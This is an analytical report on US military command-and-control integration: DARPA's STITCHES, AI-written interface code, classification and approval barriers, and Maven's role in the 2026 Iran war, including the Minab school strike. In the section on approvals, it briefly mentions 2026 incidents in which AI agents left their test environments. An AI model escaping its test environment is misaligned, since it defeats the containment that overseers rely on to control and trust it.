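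The Navy's AARGM-ER and the Air Force's Stand-in Attack Weapon both build on an earlier Navy missile, but the two programs made opposite choices about open design. The Navy program decided against an open design and didn't obtain the data rights for one, so future upgrades may take longer. The Air Force program initially proposed just fitting the Navy's components into a different shape, but the service's acquisition leaders rejected this and told it to obtain the interface rights. The missiles' technology was similar, so the difference came mainly from what senior officials demanded and funded.

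The Pentagon has also given up on getting around closed systems by building a single layer to connect its many sources of data. The CDAO began work on this "data integration layer" in 2023. After a change of leadership, it redefined the layer as a computing environment that links data held in separate systems, and officials told GAO that there would be no single repository or integration layer for the whole Pentagon. The change may be sensible, because one central store would be a huge project and an attractive target, but it leaves more boundaries between systems where somebody has to translate the data.

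A commercial platform can become the common standard by default. Officials from several organisations told GAO they feared dependence on one vendor for this reason, having seen the CDAO use a single contractor's AI software in its experiments. If 100 systems connect to one company's platform through interfaces that the company controls, switching to a competitor could mean rewriting up to 100 adapters, which could allow the company to charge more for licences. In response, the CDAO announced Open DAGIR in May 2024, an initiative meant to combine shared infrastructure with applications the government licenses from different companies.

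### DARPA's automatic translator

DARPA's tool STITCHES is designed to work without a separate translator for every pair of systems or a new common standard. It stores message formats and the translations between them as a graph. If engineers have written translations from format A to B and from B to C, the tool can find the path from A to C and generate the code for it. With this method, 99 two-way translations could be enough to connect 100 formats, provided they link all the formats into one network. However, a message translated through several formats can lose any detail that one of them cannot represent.

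STITCHES has worked in several field trials. In 2018 it passed data between a ground station and several aircraft, in a test that combined real and simulated systems, according to C4ISRNET's *Is the Google Translate of sensor systems coming* (2018). The tool also sent messages over older data links, according to Shephard Media. In a larger Air Force demonstration in 2020, described in DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), a commander had to stop incoming cruise missiles. Decision software compared thousands of options and recommended one. STITCHES then connected the computers that carried it out, without new hardware or changes to their existing software.

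Grayson told Breaking Defense that in early trials, military operators chose combinations of systems and DARPA produced the software to connect them in about 45 minutes. When an Air Force unit later took on the tool, its commander said DARPA's contractors were "unlocking the components" and handing them over like Lego bricks for his team to assemble. The 45 minutes therefore seems closer to the assembly time and probably leaves out much of the preparation.

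In the 2020 demonstration, the orders to the fighters also went out over Link 16, a data link the aircraft already had. STITCHES translated between systems that could already reach each other, so it wouldn't have helped an aircraft without a suitable radio.

By late 2020 the services wanted the tool, but nobody knew which kind of budget could pay for it, because it was neither a research project nor an existing system in need of maintenance, according to FedScoop's *DARPA program that could enable JADC2 at risk*. DARPA's money was due to run out the following spring, and the team that had built the database of translations would then break up. Grayson also said the military didn't yet have the software units that would use the tool. Mitchell Institute's *Speed Is Life* (2021) described the same problem with funding categories for integration software in general.

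The Air Force did rescue STITCHES. Its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, an electronic warfare unit, took over the tool, initially with five trained people, according to AFCEA's *Wing Advances Key Machine-to-Machine Communications Tool*. The wing wanted to build on a DARPA test that combined a radio, a radar warning receiver and a munition so that the munition could receive updates in flight. A later flight test in Arizona created a new electronic warfare capability from existing systems, according to Carkhuff in *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities*.

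The Pentagon has had STITCHES, a government-owned tool that could generate translators, since at least 2018, yet GAO reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's systems still couldn't easily share data. One explanation is that the tool was harder to use than its supporters claimed. Engineers have to write each translation in a specialised programming language, and Garza and Quadri say that some regard STITCHES as too difficult to use. AI could remove that obstacle if it was the main one, but the missing budget and units had nothing to do with the difficulty of writing code.

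### What AI-written code adds

Garza and Quadri tested whether a language model could write the translations. They further trained Phi-3, a model small enough to run on a phone, on examples made from 42 translations they had labelled by hand. It handled simple requests correctly, but on harder ones it called a function that didn't exist and got the mathematics wrong. For the aircraft-to-simulation example, it produced code with valid syntax, but Garza and Quadri hadn't verified the calculations.

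This experiment is weak evidence about current AI, because the model was small even for 2024 and had very few examples to learn from. There doesn't seem to be a published trial of a leading model on military interfaces from 2025 or 2026, so the best recent evidence comes from civilian software.

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which is roughly 33 times as long.

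Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result. But some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its source files inside Anthropic's own coding tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

Sumner's method matters for the military case. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the AI and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents then wrote the first full version in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, but none of it would run until they had fixed about 1,600 errors. Other copies of the AI reviewed each change for reasons it might fail. Most importantly, Bun already had tens of thousands of tests, which made over a million checks, and the agents kept working until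 the new version passed them all.

Even so, Sumner knows of 19 faults that the new version introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but meant something different. In one case, the old language always ran an instruction that the new language removed from the finished product, which broke part of a web development tool. The "hostile" label could cause the same kind of error between the Army and the Navy, with much worse results.

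An AI writing a translator between a radar and a ship also has no original version to copy, so somebody has to decide what the correct output is before the AI can test its work. The services could build tests by sending out a boat with a satellite navigation receiver, recording what the radar reports, and comparing the ship's display with the boat's true position. They could then reuse the recordings thousands of times in simulation. Building the tests would take ships, crews and time on a test range, but if the translations went through a shared graph, the services would need to do this for only a fraction of the possible pairs of systems.

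It would also be safer for an AI to write an adapter, software that converts the messages, than to convert them itself. In civilian research, Fraunhofer IESE's *Generative AI for Interoperability, LLM Data Conversion* compares the two methods. Having a language model convert each message adds delay and takes more computing power, and the model's output can be incomplete or invalid. Engineers can test an adapter's code before using it, and a ship could run it without a connection to a distant data centre.

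### What code cannot fix

With complete documentation and good tests, current AI could probably write most of the software for the missile boat's gateway in days, including the code that reads message formats, converts units and coordinates, and keeps track of numbers. It could also find fields whose meanings differ, but officers would have to decide what the ship should do with an identification that is 80 percent certain.

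Software can also solve part of the radio problem. Some military radios define their waveform in software, so an update can add a new data link if the antenna and other hardware support the right frequencies. Otherwise, a technician has to install equipment. A gateway reduces that work because one set of radios on the island could serve every ship within range that uses the Navy's link, without refitting any of them.

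The gateway would still need encryption keys from whoever controls each network, and the Navy would have to certify that the new data couldn't cause its weapons to misfire. An AI could prepare the evidence for certification but couldn't grant it.

AI's effect on contractors' rights is harder to predict. A capable AI might work out an undocumented format by studying recorded messages, which would weaken a company's control over the information. But the Pentagon's contract might forbid this, and knowing the format wouldn't give the Navy permission to change software that the company owns. STITCHES avoids some disputes over these rights by leaving the software alone, but it can only use data that a system already sends. If a radar doesn't transmit the accuracy of its measurements, someone has to modify the radar to make that data available.

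For many weapons, the services settle the interface rights years before the weapons enter use. Missiles and radars they are buying now will still be in service if superhuman AI arrives around 2030. An AI could quickly write an upgrade for the Air Force's new missile, because the program is obtaining the interface rights. The same upgrade to the Navy's missile might have to wait for the manufacturer to agree.

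## Do permissions and institutions set the pace?

A gateway between the Army radar and the Navy destroyer could pass every test and still sit unused for a year. Someone has to allow the radar's data onto the ship's network, security officials have to approve the software, and both services have to find the money. If most of JADC2's delay came from waiting for such decisions, an AI that wrote the gateway's code in days would save little time overall. But if leaders can force these decisions through in an emergency, the wait would be shorter than JADC2's peacetime record suggests.

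### Classified data on separate networks

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. According to GAO, command-and-control data tends to be highly classified because it often shows the current location of forces and can reveal how the United States got that information. A satellite picture of the missile boat, for example, might show an enemy how sharp the satellite's camera is.

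If the radar's track has to stay on a secret network and the satellite picture on a top-secret one, staff can't simply put both on the same map. They need a "cross-domain solution", a controlled connection that lets people or software transfer information between networks with different security rules.

Labels can restrict data further. Nobody outside the United States may see data that an official has marked NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". Officials told GAO that a secret database critical to cooperation with Australia and the United Kingdom had this label. Such labels can be hard to change, even when officials decide that sharing the data would serve US interests.

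An organisation may have the power to classify data but not to move it. The Army, for example, can decide that a radar track is secret, but that doesn't give it the authority to arrange a transfer to a network at another classification level. Officials from the combatant commands and the services told GAO that this problem contributed to some of the largest delays in sharing data.

The Pentagon's leaders have started to deal with classification. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He ordered a pilot of AI tools that help officials classify and declassify information, with a limited version due within 180 days, by early April 2027. The Air Force, which developed the tools, has said that hundreds of officials can classify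 new information and make many errors doing so, and that the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

AI should be good at assigning classification labels, since it can read quickly and apply one set of rules to every page. That would reduce the amount of mislabelled data. But a radar track might still be correctly labelled secret, and someone would still need the authority to send it elsewhere.

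In June 2026 the president gave one official, the national manager, more power over the connections. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the manager can act through an interagency committee to direct technical solutions for separating classification levels. These can include ways to keep several levels apart on the same system, which an operations centre would need in order to replace its separate displays.

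### Allies who have no agreement with each other

Even the president's consent wouldn't always be enough. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but if those two countries haven't agreed to share data with each other, the Pentagon can't put them on the same network, combatant command officials told GAO. With five partners, the United States would need five agreements of its own, and the partners would need ten more among themselves, one for each pair. A single agreement among all the partners could replace those ten if every government signed it.

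The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation of the* (2025) examined the line of effort for sharing information with allies, one of five in JADC2's implementation plan. Between July 2024 and May 2025, the evaluators reviewed policies and interviewed officials in Washington and at Central, Indo-Pacific and European Commands. They also visited the Air Force team developing a new network for allies and watched part of a coalition trial in North Carolina.

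The plan calls for data-centric security, in which each piece of data carries tags that specify who may see it, and software checks every request against them. Most existing networks for allies instead control who gets into the network, so the Pentagon needs separate networks for partners who may see different things. With five partners, there are 31 possible groups it might want to share with (2⁵ − 1). With tagged data, one network could show the missile boat's track to Japan and Australia while hiding the satellite picture from both.

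The Inspector General found that the Pentagon was making progress, but the technology was "outpacing the policy". The approach in the plan might not comply with existing rules on sharing information with foreign partners. The Pentagon had no standard way to assess the risks of a data-centric network, and a Joint Staff official said its usual security process couldn't assess them effectively. There was also no common standard for the tags. The Pentagon was still sharing classified information through many separate two-country networks.

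The Inspector General made three recommendations:

- The Air Force should define what the first usable release of its new network must do.
- The Pentagon's chief information officer should develop a standard method for assessing the risks of such networks.
- The chief information officer and the CDAO should set standards for tagging data.

Officials agreed to all three recommendations. The Inspector General closed the one calling for an assessment method, because a Pentagon risk committee had already approved a method in March 2025, and left the other two open until officials could show they had acted.

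This is some of the best evidence that consent sets the pace. The deputy secretary signed the implementation plan in March 2022, but a method for deciding whether the planned networks were safe wasn't approved for another three years. The committee spent the last 11 months of that time revising a draft. But the Air Force's network was also still in development, so quicker approval wouldn't have given allies a finished system in 2022. And in September 2026, more than a year after the evaluation, CDAO chief Cameron Stanley still said the Pentagon needed clear, high-quality tags, according to MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*.

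### Approval to run the software

Even if everyone agrees to share the data, the software that carries it needs an authority to operate. The team responsible for a system first estimates how much harm a breach could do and chooses security controls to match, such as encryption and login rules. It installs and documents those controls, and an assessor tests them. A senior "authorizing official" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the team monitors the system from then on.

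Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that approval covers people and procedures as well as software, so using the same program for a different mission requires a separate approval. Central Command's permission to plan deliveries with a program, for instance, wouldn't allow another command to choose targets with it. Organisations are supposed to reuse each other's security assessments, a practice known as reciprocity, but Carroll found that it had reduced duplication less than intended.

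Stanley said in September 2026 that the full path from a public request for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", Croxton reports. That includes choosing a vendor and agreeing a contract, so the approval alone should take less time. But Defense One's *Pentagon's innovation arm looks beyond acquisition reform to speed commercial tech buying* (2025) reported that the approval alone could take years. Estimates vary partly because people use different start and end points. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no benchmarks for how long the whole approval process, or any stage of it, takes.

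Without that data, nobody can calculate how much of the 18 months is spent waiting for consent. But faster buying alone doesn't solve the problem. If choosing a vendor took three of the 18 months, cutting that step to ten days would still leave more than 15 months.

Officials have been trying to fix the certification process since about 2013. Recent attempts include the Software Fast Track, which the Pentagon set up in May 2025 to simplify the process, according to GovCIO's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. Carroll thinks reformers have mostly neglected the first half of the process, which takes the most time for companies new to military work. A company may not know which official has both the power to approve its system and the time to look at it. Carroll's first recommendation is to publish the officials' areas of authority, which wouldn't require new technology.

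AI could still shorten other steps. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents on the compliance documents. The Pentagon has also automated requests for system access, replacing a decades-old paper form, according to the DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026). Better engineering can reduce the time people spend preparing a decision, although an official still has to make it.

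Better evidence might also help that official approve systems sooner. According to Carroll, assessors rarely understand the software, the threats, the mission and the approval process all at once, so they check documents rather than improve security. Carroll recommends using AI to attack each system continuously and report what it finds. An official could learn more about a system's security from a month of failed attacks than from a long checklist. Carroll would exclude some systems, such as those for nuclear command, from the parts of this plan that reuse approvals automatically.

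AI has also led to new approval requirements. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon rules have treated AI-written code as unverified and required a person to approve any AI-written change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This presumably includes changes to code that passes targets to a destroyer. If an AI wrote 100 adapters in a week and each took an expert two days to review, one reviewer would need 200 working days, but ten could finish in four weeks. The rule would therefore add weeks rather than years if the Pentagon had enough qualified reviewers.

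A superhuman AI would be harder to approve than an adapter. An assessor can test what an adapter does with a recorded radar message, but an AI that plans operations may face situations nobody thought to test. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments could also slow approvals by making officials more cautious about giving such agents access to military networks.

### Why services and intelligence agencies hold back

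GAO says a service may prefer to fund its own needs over joint ones when money is short. In the missile boat example, the Navy could spend money on the gateway or on more missiles for its destroyers. The missiles would help the Navy in every battle, while much of the gateway's benefit would go to a joint commander who doesn't control the Navy's budget. Even a diligent admiral who isn't hostile to the Army could therefore choose the missiles.

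Better engineering helps a little because a cheaper gateway is easier to fund. If AI cut the cost of writing the software from millions of dollars to thousands, the Navy might not argue about that expense, but it would still have to pay for radios, test ranges and the sailors who maintain the equipment.

Intelligence agencies have different reasons to withhold data. They may lose a source if an enemy learns what they know, and they have their own legal authorities and security requirements. GAO found that they often don't provide their data to the rest of the Pentagon, so JADC2's planners have to work within the agencies' restrictions. The extra coordination takes time and staff, which could be a serious problem in a fast-moving operation.

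US law also treats military and intelligence work separately, mainly under Titles 10 and 50 of the US Code. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that two of the Pentagon's current AI projects aim to break down the barriers between military and intelligence data. The Secretary of Defense can give orders to the intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, but the CIA is outside it, so a dispute with the CIA might have to go to the White House.

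### What leaders ordered in January 2026

Pentagon leaders have tried to overrule many of these refusals. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that officials should treat risk "as if we were at war". Among his orders were these:

- Within 30 days, military organisations had to give the CDAO catalogues of their data and how to access it, at every level of classification.
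- Anyone who refused a CDAO request for data had to justify this within seven days to the undersecretary for research and engineering, who could take the dispute to the deputy secretary.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement that wasn't in a statute.
- The CDAO had to arrange for the military to get the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.

Hegseth also authorised the CDAO to order the release of any Pentagon data to users with the right clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines. This is a much stronger power than the JADC2 team's right to make recommendations. In principle, the CDAO could now require the Army to release its radar data and send any refusal to more senior officials within a week.

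In May 2021, the Pentagon told its components to keep data catalogues. Almost five years later, Hegseth had to order them to hand the catalogues over, which suggests that an order doesn't achieve much unless someone enforces it.

### What officials have carried out since

Eight months after the strategy, Stanley said much of the Pentagon's data was still in old systems that modern software couldn't read directly. He was also looking at ways to make components follow data standards. In October his deputy, Andrew Mapes, said there was an expectation "from the top" that organisations would share their data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). So leaders' consent didn't by itself make the data usable, because engineers still had to extract it from the old systems, which AI could help them do.

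The order on AI models has produced clearer results, although not at the speed Hegseth wanted. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main site for commercial AI, started with Google's Gemini for unclassified work. In May, Mapes expected more models within a few months, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). By September the site also had tools from OpenAI and xAI. Its user base grew from 1.2 million in May to 1.7 million by July. Adoption is wide and the choice of companies is growing, but this evidence doesn't show whether the military gets each company's newest model within 30 days.

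Progress on classified networks is harder to judge. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to provide AI on these networks. In July, Edwards reported that several companies' tools were already available for secret data and above, but quoted Stanley as saying that the Pentagon was still "looking at" higher classification levels for GenAI.mil. On 27 October, research undersecretary Emil Michael ordered a study of how companies get approval for classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. One question was whether it was feasible for several organisations to accept a common approval. Hegseth had called for rapid reciprocity of this kind nearly ten months earlier.

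Leaders have had more success when they could change who made the decision or drop a requirement. As part of Maven's move to a program of record, Feinberg told the research and engineering office to take over security approvals from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to DefenseScoop (2026). This should speed up approvals, but it removes an outside agency's check and lets an office that wants Maven to spread decide whether the system is secure enough.

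The barrier-removal team can also waive rules that aren't in law. In the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon would treat obstacles to data sharing and authority to operate as operational risks. The announcement lists the team's powers but no waivers it had granted. A clearer example is the Pentagon's July 2026 pause of the second phase of a cybersecurity certification program for contractors. The official announcing the pause said military buying had to be on a "wartime footing", according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. As a result, companies could start work sooner, but some might be easier to hack.

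The CDAO says contracts and data requests have also become faster. Stanley told Congress that some flexible contracts now take as little as 45 days to award, when they used to take years. During the war with Iran, his teams added new sources of signals intelligence to Maven and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Commercial data is easier to get because the Pentagon can buy it without asking an intelligence agency to give up control of anything. The signals intelligence is better evidence that war can make an agency more willing to share its data, but Stanley didn't say how long it took to add those sources.

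These cases suggest that permissions inside the Pentagon could come within weeks if a secretary and a president both insisted. *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption when officials rush through security clearances for OpenBrain's staff. Leaders have less power over Congress, which would have to change statutes and provide new money, and over Japan and Australia, which would have to reach their own agreement. An AI could therefore get permission to work across US forces long before it could work across a whole coalition.

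### Whether an AI may give the order

Access to data and networks wouldn't give an AI permission to use force. The Pentagon's main rule on this, Directive 3000.09, was revised in 2023 and requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, but a legal review is still required.

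How much the directive restricts an AI depends on who or what receives the AI's orders. If an AI told the destroyer's crew to fire on the missile boat, the directive might hardly matter, because sailors would still operate the weapon. A commander with authority over the ship would also have to back the order. If the AI sent the order directly to an armed drone, the directive would apply to the drone and the software controlling it.

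Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Under the January strategy, officials are to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts, so that a company's own policies can't block a use that the law permits. The law and the Pentagon would then set most of the limits on AI orders.

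The directive is Pentagon policy rather than a statute, so Pentagon leaders could revise it without waiting for Congress. They might not need to revise it much. A commander could authorise an AI to attack missile boats within a marked area for the next six hours, then supervise the results. Lawyers would have to decide whether this involved enough human judgment, which might depend on how well the AI could distinguish a missile boat from a fishing boat. If they approved it, one decision by the commander could cover dozens of strikes.

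## What demonstrations and the 2026 Iran war show about a larger war

An AI with approved software and a commander's permission would still have to get its orders to the destroyer while an enemy tried to block them. US forces have tested parts of JADC2 on their own ranges since 2019, and in 2026 they used Maven in a war with Iran. The tests and the war are good evidence that the links can work, sometimes very fast, but weaker evidence about whether they would work in a war with a country such as China, which could do much more damage to the network.

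### Mock cruise missiles over New Mexico

The Air Force called its early trials of the Advanced Battle Management System "onramps". The first was the December 2019 exercise in which gatewayONE transferred some data. The second ran from 31 August to 3 September 2020 and had a more dramatic result.

In the second onramp, over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, US bombers stood in for enemy aircraft and a BQM-167 target drone for a cruise missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test* describes how a mix of old and new sensors tracked the drone and sent their data to a command post. Airmen there ordered an Army howitzer to fire, and its guided projectile brought the drone down. Staff supervised the network from tablets in a hangar, according to Defense One's *The Air Force’s ‘Connect Everything’ Project Just Had a Big Success* (2020). A Reaper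 drone and an F-16 fighter shot down other mock missiles in the same event, according to The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles*.

This was close to the missile boat problem, since one service used its network to direct another service's weapon. But the Air Force controlled when and where the few targets flew. In a raid by 50 missiles, the same network would have to keep 50 tracks apart, avoid sending two weapons at one missile, and try again after each miss. The projectile was also part of the achievement. Dahlgren notes in *Air Force Intercepts Missile with Hypervelocity Projectile* that the services had never before used one to shoot down a cruise missile target.

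More than two years later, the Air Force still hadn't given operators anything new, so a successful onramp was a poor guide to when units would get a working network. Because of Project Overmatch's secrecy, outsiders can't compare the Navy's trials at sea with the Air Force's onramps.

### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds

The best-known claim about speed comes from the Army's first Project Convergence, which ended at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in September 2020. Officials said that AI and autonomous systems had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, according to C4ISRNet's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). They measured from when a sensor collected its data to when a weapon received an order to engage. The result depended on network quality and on how many relays the data passed through.

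According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, also spoke of "less than 20 seconds", but he counted until the artillery opened fire. Neither measure includes the shell's flight time or the time taken to check whether it hit.

The Army set the scenario in 2035 and used only two sensors, two weapons and two targets in the final demonstrations, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. A program called FIRESTORM matched each target to a weapon, and a person approved the match. Army engineers monitored the code as the data went through. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army’s Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War* adds that the coordinates bypassed higher headquarters, which is the usual, slower route. Some of the sixtyfold gain therefore probably came from removing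 people from the path, which depends as much on a decision about authority as on better technology.

The links also failed at times. *Lessons learned* reports multiple misfires at the 23 September demonstration, which Roque watched with Army leaders. Twenty seconds is best read as the time for a good run, with engineers on hand and only two targets.

### The Army's new system in the desert

Later Army trials have been much larger. In March 2025 the Army tried an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) at Fort Irwin in California. That July it chose a team led by Anduril to build a prototype, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado then used the prototype in a live-fire exercise with 26 artillery missions.

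On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, sharply criticised its security in an internal memo. Reuters reported that he wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. According to Particle News' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of press coverage, any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of users' activity, and several outside companies' applications had serious flaws.

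An intruder in such a system could be more dangerous than a jammer. Jamming is usually obvious because the screen stops updating. An intruder who moved the missile boat five kilometres on the map would leave every link working, and the destroyer would fire at empty water.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had worked with the developer to deal with the vulnerabilities, according to Collins (2025). Most took days or weeks to fix, he said, though one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. This is a reasonable defence of a prototype, since a security review is meant to find flaws before soldiers depend on the system, but it came from the organisations building or buying it.

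Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Army leaders were saying security had shaped the platform from the beginning. That is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls", quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The platform now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The Army says it has kept out vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements, but each application still gives attackers another possible way in.

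The largest trial so far was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day event at Fort Irwin in July 2026. It involved about 10,000 people and more than 90 technologies, with participants from Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The 4th Infantry Division used the new system across the whole division for the first time at Fort Irwin, against a regiment that plays the enemy.

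Much of the rest of the exercise was simulated on computers. More than 100 simulation staff supplied extra enemy forces, the neighbouring American divisions and parts of III Armored Corps, according to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Simulation lets the Army test a corps-sized battle without paying to move a corps into the desert. But it is a less demanding test of the network in some ways, because simulated divisions don't have flat batteries or radios blocked by hills.

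The real division had both problems. Temperatures reached about 43°C, and soldiers laid wet T-shirts over Starlink satellite terminals to cool them. Hills, rocky ridges, electromagnetic interference and competition for frequencies cut the links to drones. Soldiers had to take control of drones described as autonomous and restore lost connections. These details come from American press reports collected in *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek.

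Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reported that Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, called the system "functional but not optimized". Army leaders still declared it ready for other units. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported that the corps began receiving two of the system's four layers in September, the computers and the communications equipment, with the data and application layers to follow. The general in charge of fielding the system told Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, that how quickly the rest of the Army gets it depends on money.

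### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran tested the headquarters software. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, on 28 February 2026, according to a Central Command figure cited in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping to make this possible and says the number of targets was ten times what the military could have struck before. CSIS gives no earlier number to support the comparison. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

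Maven's image-recognition models marked possible targets, and the software ranked them and compared the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

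Targeting traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that human officers were supposed to review every target before a strike order went out. So although Maven played an important part in choosing targets, the war didn't test an AI in command.

The first day's total is also a poor measure of how quickly the network could react. Planners had chosen targets in the days before the war, and many of them, such as naval bases, couldn't move. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The staff still had Maven, so something other than the software must have lowered the pace. They may have been running out of prepared targets, or of aircraft and munitions to hit them.

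Exercises in 2023 and 2024 give a better idea of how much staff Maven saves. According to an assessment CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of about 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had used more than 2,000 staff. Exercise conditions may have favored the smaller cell, but they probably don't explain all of a hundredfold difference in staff.

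Events in 2026 also gave some evidence of how easily the Pentagon could add a new AI model to Maven. Anthropic's Claude had been Maven's language model, but that year the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use. Emil Michael, the research undersecretary, said classified systems took "a lot of work to integrate on" and that he couldn't easily switch on other models. Palantir says its software works with any model. Both could be true, since software that accepts any model may still need months of security and engineering work for each one.

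### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon hadn't published its investigation by late September, but officials involved in it described a series of smaller failures to reporters. They spoke anonymously, so others can't yet check their account against the evidence.

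The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a playground by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The target went into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it in its recommendations for the first day.

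Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Officials had told the *New York Times* in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. But the two explanations overlap, because relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is also a human error. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

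The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials blamed the rush to finalise targets as well.

The network was working well when this error occurred, so Iranian jamming was not the cause. The data was about nine years out of date, and the correction existed in another American system. JADC2 is meant to connect systems like these. The error also shows a risk in measuring the network by targets per day, since a faster system also spreads wrong labels faster.

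### What Iran could reach

Iran attacked the equipment that connects and directs US forces. On the first day of the war, a drone hit the Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain, and satellite images later showed damage to its large satellite communications terminals, according to Military Times' *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026). Iran also damaged a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar, using drones that cost an estimated $20,000 to $60,000 each, and apparently destroyed the radar that a missile-defence battery in Jordan needed to search for targets by itself.

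The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US sites, using images taken up to 14 April. The 228 included two satellite communications sites at al-Udeid Air Base in Qatar. The count is partial, and some of the sites may have been empty when Iran hit them. Experts told the Post that the damage probably hadn't significantly limited the US bombing campaign.

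The Fifth Fleet's headquarters moved to Tampa, Florida. This is good evidence for the fast view, because the staff could keep working from another continent after losing their building. This worked only because enough long-distance links remained.

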